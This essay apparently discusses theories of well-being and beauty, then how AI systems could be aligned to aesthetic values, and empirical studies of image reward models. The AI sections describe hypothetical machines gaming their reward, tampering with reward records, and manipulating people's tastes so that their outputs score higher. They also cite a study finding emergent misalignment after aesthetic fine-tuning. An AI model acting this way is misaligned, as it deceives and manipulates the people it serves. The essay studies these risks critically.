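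*Hybrid* theorists try to avoid both problems by requiring that a person both have objective goods and want, enjoy or love them. Parfit suggested that what is good for someone might be having knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and awareness of beauty "while strongly wanting just these things". On this proposal, joyless awareness of beauty has no value, and neither do many pleasures taken in other things. In *Well-being as enjoying the good*, Kagan (2009) explores the view that being well off consists in taking pleasure in objective goods. According to PhilPapers, Robert Adams describes well-being as enjoyment of the excellent and Richard Kraut describes it as loving things worth loving.

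Moore's account of appreciating beauty has the same structure. He thought a person has to see a thing's beautiful qualities and respond with an appropriate feeling, and that neither is worth much alone. Someone might hear every note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, and even feel the right emotion, without noticing how the notes are related. Moore thought this experience would lack much of the value of hearing the symphony properly.

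The pleasure must also be taken in the good thing itself. Hurka imagines someone who reads poetry without enjoying it while enjoying some chocolate. This person has both an objective good and a pleasure, but not the extra value that comes from enjoying poetry. Kagan adds that the person must believe that what she enjoys is good. The nights Noël Carroll spends reading horror novels that he loves but considers bad would not meet this condition.

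Hurka concludes that the enjoyment in these theories isn't really a subjective element. It adds value because it is *fitting*, which means roughly that its object deserves it. Whether Ruth's delight fits the sugary highlights doesn't depend on whether she thinks it fits or is glad to feel it. This is why the dispute over whether beauty is objective matters so much to hybrid theorists. If it is, Ruth's delight fits the Caravaggio better than it fits the copy, but if beauty is subjective, her delight makes each painting beautiful for her, so it fits both automatically and requiring enjoyment to be fitting rules nothing out.

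| Theory | If beauty is objective | If beauty is subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | The two afternoons do Ruth equal good | Equal good |
| Desire satisfaction | The original does more if she wants to see real beauty; equal if she wants only to enjoy herself | Equal good on either desire |
| Objective list that includes pleasure and awareness of true beauty | The original does more, but her pleasure in the copy still counts in full | Equal good |
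| Strict hybrid | The original does much more, and the copy may do her little or no good | Equal good |

Invented numbers make the difference between the last two rows clearer. Suppose each afternoon gives Ruth 10 units of delight, and we score beauty from 0 to 1. If beauty is objective, suppose the original scores 1 and the copy 0.3. A list theorist might add up to 10 units for awareness of beauty to the delight, which makes 20 for the original and 13 for the copy. A strict hybrid theorist might multiply the delight by the beauty of its object, which makes 10 and 3. If beauty is subjective, both paintings score 1, so the list theorist counts 20 for each and the hybrid theorist 10. If an error theorist is right that nothing is beautiful, both score 0, so the list theorist counts 10 for each and the hybrid theorist 0. The hedonist counts 10 for each in all three cases.

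No philosopher mentioned here proposes these formulas, but they show what a strict hybrid theorist risks by making the value of Ruth's delight depend entirely on the beauty of what delights her. A list theorist who left out pleasure would face the same risk, though few people would want to leave it out.

Some will take this as a reason to reject strict hybrid theories. Hooker argues that innocent pleasure is good for people even when its source is trivial or rests on a false belief, and rejects the view that the elements of well-being have to come in combination. It seems harsh to say that Ruth got nothing out of her afternoon in the hotel. A more moderate hybrid theorist can avoid saying so by giving pleasure some value of its own, and extra value when it fits its object. This makes the theory more believable and less dependent on the dispute about beauty. Hurka suspects that once we understand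 the elements properly, the value of the combination may be no more than the sum of its parts. The theory would then be hard to tell from a list that included fitting enjoyment.

Hybrid theorists need a standard by which Ruth's delight can be misplaced, and moderate objectivism provides one, so they don't need beauty to be robustly objective. The details of the standard matter in the case of the drug that makes everyone love grey boxes and lose interest in sunsets. A hedonist thinks that people who have taken it are as well off as before, provided the boxes delight them as much as the sunsets did. A strict hybrid theorist who ties the standard to the tastes humans have now must conclude that they have lost most of the good that beauty used to do them, even though they will never notice. If she lets the standard change with people's tastes, she can agree with the hedonist that they have lost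 nothing.

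## What would a machine have to be told about beauty?

Philosophers disagree about how much a painting's beauty benefits the person enjoying it. But someone who wants a machine to produce beauty first has to say what the machine should produce.

### The bug-eyed monster

The covers of old science-fiction magazines often showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. In *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the goals of advanced AI, imagines an artist named Fred explaining why an alien would want her. Fred says the monster may be an alien, but it isn't stupid, and it can see that soft skin is nicer than slimy scales.

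Yudkowsky thinks Fred has left something out. How attractive a thing is depends on the admirer as well as on the thing, so attractiveness is a function with two inputs:

attractiveness(admirer, thing) = a number

Fred treats it as a function with one:

attractiveness(thing) = a number

This is like asking whether a building is on the left or the right of the road without saying which way you are driving.

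You can get a function with one input by fixing the admirer, which programmers call *currying*. Adding takes two numbers, but if you fix the first as 2, you get "add 2", which takes one. If you fix the admirer as Fred, you get a function that gives the woman a score of, say, 5. If you fix it as the monster, you get a different function, which gives her 0.01 and a slime mould 3. Fred and the monster can agree about all these scores, but the monster doesn't use Fred's function to decide whom to carry off.

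This example doesn't refute robust objectivism about beauty. Hardly anyone thinks sexual attractiveness is independent of admirers, but a robust objectivist thinks beauty is, so she would say that a monster who finds slime moulds lovelier than Venice is wrong. Still, she should accept that the monster could know exactly what humans find beautiful and not care. So a designer has to choose a function and also get the machine to act on it, and only the choice of function depends on what beauty is.

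The designer could deal with the admirer in at least three ways:

- *Leave the admirer out.* The machine aims at things with a certain property, whether or not anyone responds to them.
- *Fill in the people who are around.* The machine aims at things that delight them as they are at the time.
- *Fill in the people they would become on reflection.* The machine aims at things that would delight them if they knew more and had thought more.

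A language model can already use the word "beautiful" much as people do, but people use it without having settled whether they mean something objective or subjective. A powerful machine asked only for beauty could do very different things depending on which is meant.

### Aiming at a property of things

A robust objectivist will want the machine to aim at beauty itself, regardless of who responds to it. A moderate objectivist who ties the standard to the tastes humans have now might want the same, because with those tastes fixed, how beautiful something is depends only on the thing itself.

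If Sibley is right, no list of colours, shapes and proportions guarantees that a thing is beautiful, so neither the moderate nor the robust objectivist can write down what beauty is for a machine. The machine will have to learn from examples, and people will have to say which examples are beautiful. That suits the moderate objectivist, but the robust objectivist has to treat people's responses as evidence of a mind-independent property, with no way to check how accurate they are. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider how evolutionary debunking arguments bear on the main technical approaches to aligning AI. If the debunking argument against mind-independent beauty succeeds, the training data could be wrong throughout, and collecting more wouldn't correct it.

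Both designers also have to worry about *strong optimisation*, which means searching very thoroughly for whatever scores highest. Alice Helliwell, a philosopher who works on AI art, gives an example in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*. A machine that learns from people's love of landscape paintings might conclude that they like green things, when they actually like trees. Few people would notice the mistake if the machine only ranked ordinary paintings, because paintings with trees in them are mostly green. But if it searched for the highest possible score, it might produce a plain green canvas. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives a more alarming example, in which developers train an AI to make humans smile and it covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. More training examples would reduce such errors, but a machine that can make things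 nobody has ever seen will search where it has no examples to correct it.

Scoring each object accurately wouldn't be enough either. If the most beautiful possible building scores 100 and the next best scores 99, a machine that maximizes the total score will put up the same building everywhere. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the values whose loss would most damage the future. Boredom is also hard to specify, because people don't tire of everything that repeats. They don't get bored with breathing, and a terrace of identical houses may be beautiful partly because the houses are identical. The designer would have to score whole cities, and the machine would have to learn which kinds of repetition spoil them.

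One clear advantage of aiming at a property is that the machine can't raise its score by changing people's tastes, because the score doesn't depend on them. But its score also doesn't fall if people come to dislike what it builds, so after a few centuries they might be living in a city that only their ancestors would have enjoyed.

### Aiming at people's responses

Subjectivists have an obvious reason to aim at people's responses instead. Error theorists and hedonists could choose the same aim.

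It is also the easiest aim to teach, because people show what they like when they rate pictures, choose between buildings or stay longer in some streets than in others. The designer would still have to decide what to do when Ana loves a building and Ben hates it, even if the machine knew exactly what each of them felt.

Strong optimisation causes trouble because a machine can get better responses from people without making better things. It might interfere with the measurements. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that people reward by pressing a button when it pleases them, and that goes on to fill the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward. A designer could try to prevent this by defining the aim as people's actual delight rather than the record of it. But the machine could also change what delights them, and then the delight would be real. A drug that made everyone love plain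 grey boxes would meet this aim very well, because the boxes are easy to make.

Nobody has to build in a wish to manipulate people for this to happen. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that existing methods of alignment treat human preferences as fixed, and they work out what can happen when preferences change. In their model, a person is in some *cognitive state* θ at each moment, which includes tastes, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates things. What the machine does can change θ. If each step counts for as much as the person values it at the time, the machine maximises

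*R*<sub>θ₀</sub>(step 0) + *R*<sub>θ₁</sub>(step 1) + *R*<sub>θ₂</sub>(step 2) + …

where *R*<sub>θ</sub> is the score that the person gives when in state θ.

The main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one the machine shows him at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. The total reaches +100 by the third step, so a machine that plans more than two steps ahead does best by converting him, even though he would have objected beforehand.

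The same sums work for taste. Suppose Ben's surroundings please him at 6 out of 10 each day and the machine can't improve on that. It could instead surround him with concrete, which he would score at 2 a day for thirty days, until he came to love it and scored it at 9. Over *N* days, where *N* is more than 30, the totals are:

- leaving his taste alone: 6*N*
- changing it: 2 × 30 + 9(*N* − 30) = 9*N* − 210

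Changing his taste scores higher once *N* is more than 70. A machine that plans two months ahead will therefore leave Ben's taste alone, but one that plans a year ahead will change it. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for cases in which a person has two possible states and can't go back to the first. In these cases, a machine that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the best average score after it is higher than the best average without it.

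Limiting how far ahead a machine plans won't always stop it from influencing people, because some influence works quickly. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A machine that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead will take the lost trust into account.

### Whose taste should count when tastes change?

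Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's evaluations should count. Here they are, applied to Ben:

| What scores the result | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Ben's taste at each moment | Converting him pays if the machine plans far enough ahead |
| Ben's taste at the end | Converting him may pay at once, because his earlier objections count for nothing |
| Ben's taste at the start | The machine may hold him to his old taste after he has good reason to change it |
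| The tastes Ben would have had without the machine | The machine has no reason to help him develop a better taste than that, and may still influence him in ways he wouldn't want |
| Ben's taste at each moment, with a ban on altering how it develops | The machine may have to do nothing |
| Ben's taste at each moment, with no planning beyond the next step | Quick influence still pays, and the machine is less capable |
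| One taste that the designer picks as the right one | The designer has to know which, and pursuing it may still change Ben's taste |
| Every taste Ben could come to have, each of which must find the result at least as good as the machine's doing nothing | There may be nothing else that they all accept |

Each rule either rewards influence that people may not want or makes the machine too cautious to be much use. The examples are small and invented, so they show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the machine already knows everyone's tastes and how they would change, and the problem still arises, so better value learning wouldn't remove it.

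Two of these rules correspond to the two readings of the grey-box case. Counting Ben's taste at each moment is like letting the standard of beauty change with people's tastes, and counting only his taste at the start is like fixing the standard to the tastes people have now. The choice between them determines whether a machine has a reason to change people's tastes by putting something in the water.

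A rule forbidding machines to change anyone's taste would be too simple. Carroll and colleagues note that the numbers in Bob's story also fit a different story, in which the influence seems desirable. Suppose a machine plays Bach's fugues to a woman who finds them monotonous, until she comes to love them. She scores the first hours low and the later hours high, as Bob did, but few people would say that anyone had wronged her. A machine that has only the scores can't tell whether it has educated someone or acted on them like a drug.

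A moderate objectivist could let the machine change people's tastes only by helping them notice features a work actually has, such as how the voices in a fugue fit together. The rule is sensible, but a clever machine might evade it by covering its grey boxes with tiny variations and teaching people to spot them.

A subjectivist can't say that the woman's new taste is better than her old one, but can ask whether she wanted it to change. Many people want to learn to enjoy music they find too difficult, and very few want a drug that would make them love boxes. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model can express such wishes only indirectly, and suggest letting people evaluate the changes in themselves. The machine would have to ask beforehand, because once Ben loves concrete, he will probably be glad his taste changed.

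Designers could also avoid giving a machine such a broad aim. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people with a stake in them, instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences. An architect shouldn't keep pressing a client until he likes concrete, and the same standard could apply to a machine that designs houses. This would rule out a good deal of manipulation. But an architect also has to decide which designs are worth showing to the client, and a machine would still need some idea of what is beautiful to do that.

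### Aiming at what people would love on reflection

Moderate objectivists may prefer to aim at the responses people would have after learning and thinking more. A subjectivist could agree if she cares more about what people would come to love than about what they love today.

The best-known proposal of this kind is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Yudkowsky intended as a goal for a very powerful AI. He starts with a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky says the man's *volition* is to get box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Humanity's volition is, similarly, what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The machine should act where these wishes cohere. A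 strong and settled wish in 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one in 60%, so this is different from a majority vote.

The proposal covers human wishes in general, and it clearly applies to taste. When Ben asks the council to demolish the library after seeing it from the car park, his request is like asking for box A. If he would love the reading room once he saw it, his volition is to keep the building.

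No one can supply direct data about this, because no one has finished reflecting. The machine could learn from people who have gone part of the way, for instance by comparing what they liked before and after ten years of studying architecture. Beyond that it has to predict, and Yudkowsky describes three difficulties:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. Ana might come to love Baroque churches or Japanese gardens, depending on which she studies.
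- *Muddle* is inconsistency. Someone might find any new building vulgar and, once it has aged, complain that the street looks shabby.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now. Ben might accept the library after one visit to the reading room or only after years of study, or he might find his reflective taste completely incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky's answer is that the machine should be much more cautious about promoting things than about preventing their loss. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the machine finds our wishes too chaotic to predict, it should leave the problem alone, call a programmer or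 shut down. His advice is quite good for concrete libraries, since it would make sense to keep one that a later generation may love, but not to build a thousand more for the same reason.

The caution makes strong optimisation less dangerous, but I doubt it is enough to make optimisation safe. The machine has only a model of what people would love on reflection. If it searches for whatever the people in the model would love most, it may find something they would love only because the model is wrong, much as the search for a beautiful landscape found the green canvas. Reflection also involves hearing arguments and having new experiences. If the machine can choose which ones, it might lead the imagined Ana to love almost anything, and so change her taste instead of the real Ana's.

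Yudkowsky would extrapolate people's wishes in the way those people want, which runs into Carlsmith's problem of how to choose a process of idealisation. Yudkowsky also warns that calling a process "extrapolation" proves nothing, since the name could be given to a process that imagines replacing a man with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

Carroll and colleagues count extrapolated volition among the rules under which the designer picks one set of preferences as the right one. They show that pursuing those preferences can lead people to stop holding them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant could encourage him until he became one, but then he would hate it. Similarly, Ana might choose, on reflection, to live among bare white walls, and then long for ornament after a year.

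Yudkowsky says a helpful friend shouldn't act on a guess about your wishes that you wouldn't readily agree with. If Ben has heard all the arguments and still hates concrete, a friend shouldn't decorate his house with it. Yudkowsky thinks AI calls for different precautions, but it is hard to see why Ben should accept a concrete bedroom because a machine predicts that a wiser Ben would like it.

### Places nobody will see

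Suppose the machine can also reshape a valley on a distant planet that nobody will ever see or hear about. Whether this is worth doing depends largely on the machine's aim.

If a machine aims at beauty as a property of things, a valley that no one will ever see counts as much as one outside a city. Nearly all of the universe is out of human sight, so a powerful machine with this aim might do most of its work there, and might take land and materials that people need. Giving unseen beauty a very small value wouldn't prevent this if there were enough unseen valleys. The designer would have to give unseen beauty no value at all or tell the machine that people always come first, and a robust objectivist can consistently do either.

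If the machine aims at people's responses, it has no reason to leave the valley beautiful rather than turn it into Moore's heap of filth. The same aim could cause trouble in more ordinary cases, because showing people pictures of a lovely valley may take less effort than looking after the real one. The designer could count people's wishes about the world as well as their pleasure. Ruth's wish that a valley she will never see should stay beautiful would then give the machine a reason to preserve it, at least if the designer also stops the machine from getting rid of the wish.

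If the machine aims at what people would want on reflection, it has to predict what they would conclude about Moore's two worlds. Moore and Sidgwick disagreed about unseen beauty, so people's conclusions are likely to vary widely. Yudkowsky's caution suggests that the machine shouldn't wreck beautiful places without need, but shouldn't devote much effort to making new ones where nobody will go. That policy seems about right, and it is more moderate than what either of the simpler aims would produce.

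### Should a machine share human taste completely?

All three aims assume that a machine should be as faithful as possible to some standard of beauty. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that people shouldn't want a machine to share all their aesthetic values. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The aim of value alignment, as people usually describe it, is to align AI with human values in general, and these include aesthetic values.
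2. An AI that fully shared our present aesthetic values would give us only what we already appreciate.
3. Some art that we don't yet appreciate is worth having.
4. So we shouldn't want AI to be fully aligned with our aesthetic values.

Helliwell offers this in support of the philosopher Martin Peterson, who defends what he calls the *moderate value alignment thesis*. As she explains it in the interview, Peterson thinks AI should share some human values but not all of them all the time, partly because people are often poor judges of what is good for them or for the environment. She doesn't think bad taste in a machine is as serious as a threat to human life, but she compares an AI that always satisfies our present taste to chatbots that tell users whatever they want to hear.

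Helliwell also has to show that a machine's taste could differ from ours. One of her examples is an image classifier, a system that sorts pictures into categories, that relied more on texture than on shape, whereas people do the reverse. This is best treated as a historical finding about a certain kind of classifier. Helliwell calls it a fairly minimal example and allows that developers could try to correct the difference. It also doesn't show a difference in taste, because a system can use the texture of fur to recognise a cat without liking that texture.

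Another example is a machine with a different threshold for boredom. If a tiny change made a picture count as new, the machine might go on producing almost the same picture forever. This shows how a machine could depart from human taste, but it is no argument for allowing that, and most people would want the threshold fixed.

The argument for partial alignment depends more on the possibility of new aesthetic values. Helliwell admits she can't describe a value that nobody yet recognises, so she uses a related case, the weirdness of some AI images. Image generators have given people extra fingers and misplaced features, and some artists have deliberately pushed the systems further in that direction. Helliwell thinks this weirdness is interesting partly because a human artist wouldn't fail in the same way. Vlaad (2026) also argues that some AI-generated artworks have unique aesthetic properties.

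Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that a machine should have different values from ours. People came to enjoy the extra fingers out of ordinary human amusement and curiosity. The machine only had to make mistakes that people could look at, without valuing extra fingers itself, and most of its mistakes presumably interested nobody.

One of Helliwell's interviewers raises the related objection that innovative art may show people more of what they already valued, such as beauty, grace or complexity, rather than create new values. The first audience of *The Rite of Spring* might have had a taste for that kind of dissonance without knowing it. A machine fully aligned with their real values could then have written the piece, and making its taste any less like theirs would have been a mistake.

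Helliwell replies that the machine couldn't have detected a buried taste. Proposals for value learning usually rely on people's preferences and behaviour, and people with a buried taste don't behave as if they had it. A machine that learned from the behaviour of Stravinsky's first audience would therefore have avoided the dissonance, whether people later acquired a taste for it or had one buried all along. She says she would probably concede the point if somebody showed how a system could detect values that people don't know they have.

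This is a good reply if the machine aims at people's present responses. It is weaker if the machine aims at what they would love on reflection, because that means trying to find buried tastes. There is also somewhat more evidence than Helliwell suggests. A machine could study how other audiences came to love music they first hated, and predict that these listeners might do the same after ten hearings. It would often be wrong, as people who commission new music often are. Many people also say they want art to surprise them. A machine that acted on this wish would sometimes give them things they disliked, but it would be more closely aligned with their values than one that never did. Helliwell's argument therefore seems to count more against copying people's present likes than against sharing their values.

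She recognizes that artistic freedom could go wrong. In one of her thought experiments, an AI learns that people enjoy eating in the dark because losing one sense sharpens the others. It then thinks of permanently damaging their eyesight so that they always have a similar experience. The result might be original and even aesthetically rewarding, but it would be terrible to do to anyone. So the machine would need to share our moral values closely even if it were free to depart from our taste.

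It may be hard to give a machine unusual taste without also changing how it behaves elsewhere. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) trained several language models on expressions of unpopular aesthetic preferences. The training data contained nothing obviously harmful, but the models became misaligned much more broadly, and further tests suggested that the preferences' unpopularity was the cause. The models learned to state odd tastes, which is different from composing unfamiliar music, and the experiment doesn't show that every machine with unusual taste would behave badly. But a designer who follows Helliwell's advice can't assume that a machine will be unusual only in its art, and would have to test its behaviour elsewhere.

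## Whose taste do present AI systems learn?

Companies that build image generators train reward models on people's judgements of pictures, without first settling what beauty is. The taste a generator learns therefore depends on whom the engineers asked, what they asked, and which answers they kept.

### How engineers teach a generator what looks good

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores any picture for how good it looks. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher, built it for LAION, a non-profit he founded to publish free datasets and models. Engineers at Stability AI then trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on pictures that had scored well. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings behind the predictor to three sources:

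| Pictures | Number | Who rated them | Median ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from an online contest site | 255,530 | Members of the English-language site, 2002–2012 | 201 |
| AI-generated images | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| Images chosen to teach it about lettering and logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

The predictor is supposed to estimate how much people would say they like a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. But members of the contest site rated how good a photograph was as an entry on a set theme. Photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower votes. Some unconventional photographs split the voters, and Schuhmann lost that information by averaging the votes. Most of the other pictures had a single rating, so nobody could tell a lasting preference from a careless click. Schuhmann gave the three sources equal status because that suited what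 he called his "subjective taste".

Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, a score researchers often treat as the mark of high quality. Those 177 included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's Egyptian, Islamic, or Greek and Roman departments, or from its department of African, Oceanian and ancient American art. In a collection of mostly modern Western paintings, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted French street scenes, reached 6.5, compared with one of 762 Picassos and none of 479 Dalís.

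Not all of these results show a bias against particular cultures. Many of the low-scoring museum pictures are photographs of pots, statues and armour, and the predictor tends to give three-dimensional objects low scores. But that can't explain the gap between the scores for Cortès and Picasso. Contest photographers mostly rated photographs, so it isn't surprising that a model trained on their votes gives high scores to paintings that look like good photographs.

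Newer reward models often learn from comparisons instead of scores. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, describe how they built one. An annotator sees two pictures for the same written request, or *prompt*, and picks one, considering how it looks, how well it fits the prompt and whether it hangs together. Between 9 and 19 annotators judge each pair. The reward model learns to give each picture a score *r*, and in the standard version of the method the scores predict people's choices like this:

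probability that people prefer picture 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)</sup>)

When two pictures have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person will prefer either one is 0.5, and a lead of two points raises it to about 0.88 for the higher-scoring picture. Training adjusts the model so that the pictures people picked tend to get the higher scores. Ma and colleagues also train the model to estimate how uncertain each score is, because annotators are sometimes inconsistent. On test pairs from their own dataset, the model's predictions matched people's choices 76.9% of the time.

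Engineers can use the scores to filter training pictures, as Stability AI did, or to pick the best of many outputs. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the generator makes pictures, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the generator to make high-scoring kinds of picture more often. Users then get more of those kinds of picture, whether or not they asked for them.

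### Are the raters true judges?

Developers train language models on people's ratings in a similar way. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) describes this as "industrializing Hume's standard", since it pools the verdicts of many judges, who are presumably experts. The comparison is generous, because the people who rated pictures for Schuhmann mostly just had an interest in photography or AI, and Hume required much more of his true judges.

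Ma and colleagues chose their annotators more carefully. They had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of pictures, and accepted an annotator only if he or she agreed with the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs from this set. An annotator with a practised but unusual eye could fail this test. It also can't show that the artists' choices were good ones, which is much the same circularity that Kivy thought he had found in Hume.

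For most of the new pairs, Ma and colleagues also kept only those where the annotators agreed enough to give more than 95% confidence in the answer. This removes careless answers, but also pairs on which people's tastes really differ. The filter therefore exaggerates agreement, much as Hönekopp's choice of only the most and least attractive faces did. A model trained on the remaining pairs will learn very little about where people disagree.

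New models can also learn old tastes. To choose photographs for their dataset, Ma and colleagues used an automatic aesthetic predictor, apparently Schuhmann's, and kept the top 10% in each category. If it was his, people who voted in photography contests before 2012 still have some influence on a reward model from 2025.

### Asking for an ugly picture

Some people want a picture that most raters would mark down. An artist might ask for clashing colours, a blurred figure or a frightened face. In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how AI systems respond to such requests.

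Researchers had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions so that each asked for two to four qualities that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting or a gloomy mood. Ten image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten caption. Nine of the generators came from the Flux and Stable Diffusion families, and the tenth was Google's Nano Banana. Several had been trained further to please people. The same language model judged which picture in each pair better fitted the rewritten caption, and human judges largely agreed with it.

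DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev trained partly on an earlier reward model in the HPS series, did very badly. About 64% of the time, the picture it made from the unconventional request was no closer to that request than the one it made from the ordinary caption. HPSv3 scores show a similar result. A generator that follows instructions should score much lower on its deliberately unattractive pictures than on its ordinary ones. The drop was 9.4 points for Nano Banana and 3.2 for Flux Dev, but only 1.1 for DanceFlux.

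So generators needn't override such requests, and training on mainstream taste seems to make some generators worse at following them. But the judge found no significant fall in how often a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on another reward model, PickScore, followed the request, even though its unconventional pictures were also prettier than the original version's.

The reward models had a similar fault. When Guo and colleagues gave HPSv3 the unconventional request and both pictures, it scored the better-fitting picture higher only 38.1% of the time. BLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and has no training on people's preferences, did so 96.5% of the time. With pairs of pictures that differed only in a person's expression, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher in 19% of cases when the prompt asked for anger. BLIP did so in 96% of cases, so these requests are not too hard for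 a machine to interpret.

Guo and colleagues repeated the test with 2,928 photographs whose makers seem to have used blur, grain or harsh exposure on purpose. For each photograph, they generated a clean picture of the same subject from a prompt that left out the style, then had HPSv3 score both pictures against a prompt that included the style. The clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average. Under the standard formula, a lead that size implies that people would almost certainly choose the clean picture, even though it doesn't match the prompt.

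Their most striking example is weaker evidence. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while typical polished AI images can score between 10 and 15. But the formula uses only the difference between the scores of two pictures for the same prompt. Adding ten points to every picture for one prompt would change none of the predictions, so it isn't clear what a comparison between different prompts means. *The Scream* is also a great painting without obviously being a beautiful one. A low score might be a fair judgement of its beauty but a badly wrong judgement of its artistic merit, and a single number can't express both.

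### The case for a mainstream default

When someone asks for a picture of a dog on a beach and says nothing about style, the system has to guess what they would like, and the average taste is a sensible guess. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, used ratings of 347 photographs by 511 people. A photograph's average rating was generally closer to a given person's rating than another person's rating was.

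With a mainstream default, people also don't have to ask for a picture to be in focus. Some requests are ambiguous, too. Someone who asks for a bleak, badly lit street may want an attractive picture of one, like a still from an old detective film.

This is a good defence of what a system does when the user hasn't said what she wants, but it doesn't justify ignoring her when she has. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably follow general preferences by default, but they think explicit requests must take priority, and that developers should distinguish harmful pictures from ones they merely dislike. That seems right whichever view of beauty is true. A subjectivist has no reason to put the raters' responses above the user's. A moderate objectivist may think the user has asked for an ugly picture, but people can have good reasons to want one, for example in satire.

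Guo and colleagues also worry about what they call *reversed alignment*, in which people adapt their taste to the machine. They didn't test whether this happens, but Cutting's experiment with Impressionist paintings makes it fairly plausible, since people now see so many polished AI images.

### Learning one person's taste

Instead of learning an average, a system can learn what each user likes. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 AI-generated images from roughly 200 people, with about 15 people rating each image. They then trained a model to predict each person's rating from the image, its prompt, facts such as the person's age, and a profile learned from that person's earlier ratings. For a new user, the model uses a few of her ratings to find the people in its training data with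 the most similar preferences, then blends their profiles.

The hard test is a pair of images that people disagree about. If Ana prefers the first image and Ben prefers the second, a reward model with one score for each image must be right about one person and wrong about the other, so it can't do better than 50% on such pairs. The personal predictor was right 61.44% of the time for people whose ratings it had trained on and 55.23% of the time for new people.

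Private taste is partly predictable, but five points above chance isn't much for a new user. It's hard to say how much better a perfect predictor could do. Some of the conflicts must come from noise, since people move a slider slightly differently from one image to the next. Maerten and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary pairs rose to nearly 80% when they ignored pairs that a person had scored similarly. To find the highest possible accuracy, they would need people to rate the same images twice, as Hönekopp's raters did with faces.

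Personalisation improved accuracy only slightly on ordinary pairs, including near-ties. The personalised predictor was right about new people's choices 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which uses no information about the user. This further supports using average taste as a default.

But a score that is useful for judging pictures can be harmful as a target. Maerten and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts repeatedly to raise the score of the resulting picture, using either their own predictor or a general reward model. Then they showed people pairs of pictures and computed a rating for each method on the Elo scale, which chess players use:

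| How the picture was made | Rating |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the person judging | 1065 |
| Optimised for somebody else | 1038 |
| Not optimised | 1016 |
| Optimised for HPSv3 | 959 |

If this is the usual Elo scale, people would choose a picture made for them over one made for somebody else about 54% of the time, and the original over the HPSv3 version about 58% of the time. Ma and colleagues had found that HPSv3 ranks generators almost exactly as people do, with a correlation of 0.94. Both results can be true, because HPSv3 may pick out good pictures among those that generators normally make, while optimising for its scores produces oversaturated ones that people tend to like less.

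Ma and colleagues also used HPSv3 to improve pictures and reported that people liked the results. But they compared the results only with pictures improved by other reward models, not with the originals, so they couldn't have noticed if optimising had made the pictures worse. Maerten and colleagues did include the originals, but their study covered only six users and 18 prompts, and those users had helped to train the predictor.

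### The taste of language models

Language models can also rate pictures without being trained specifically to do so. Abe and colleagues gave the 347 photographs to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were leading models in mid-2025. The models' average ratings were about 1.3 or 1.4 points higher than people's on a nine-point scale, but otherwise followed them closely. A person's rating was typically closer to a model's than to another person's. If the models' ratings reflected anyone's taste, it was roughly the average participant's.

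Abe and colleagues found a weaker resemblance between people and models in the emotions and bodily sensations that accompanied the ratings. For both, pictures rated as beautiful went with more reported joy and satisfaction, and other pictures with more disgust. But beauty was also strongly linked with awe in the models' responses, while people's responses showed no clear link. People who found a picture beautiful tended to report a sensation in the upper abdomen. The models' responses didn't follow this pattern, and several models' responses indicated less sensation in the hands and feet for beautiful pictures.

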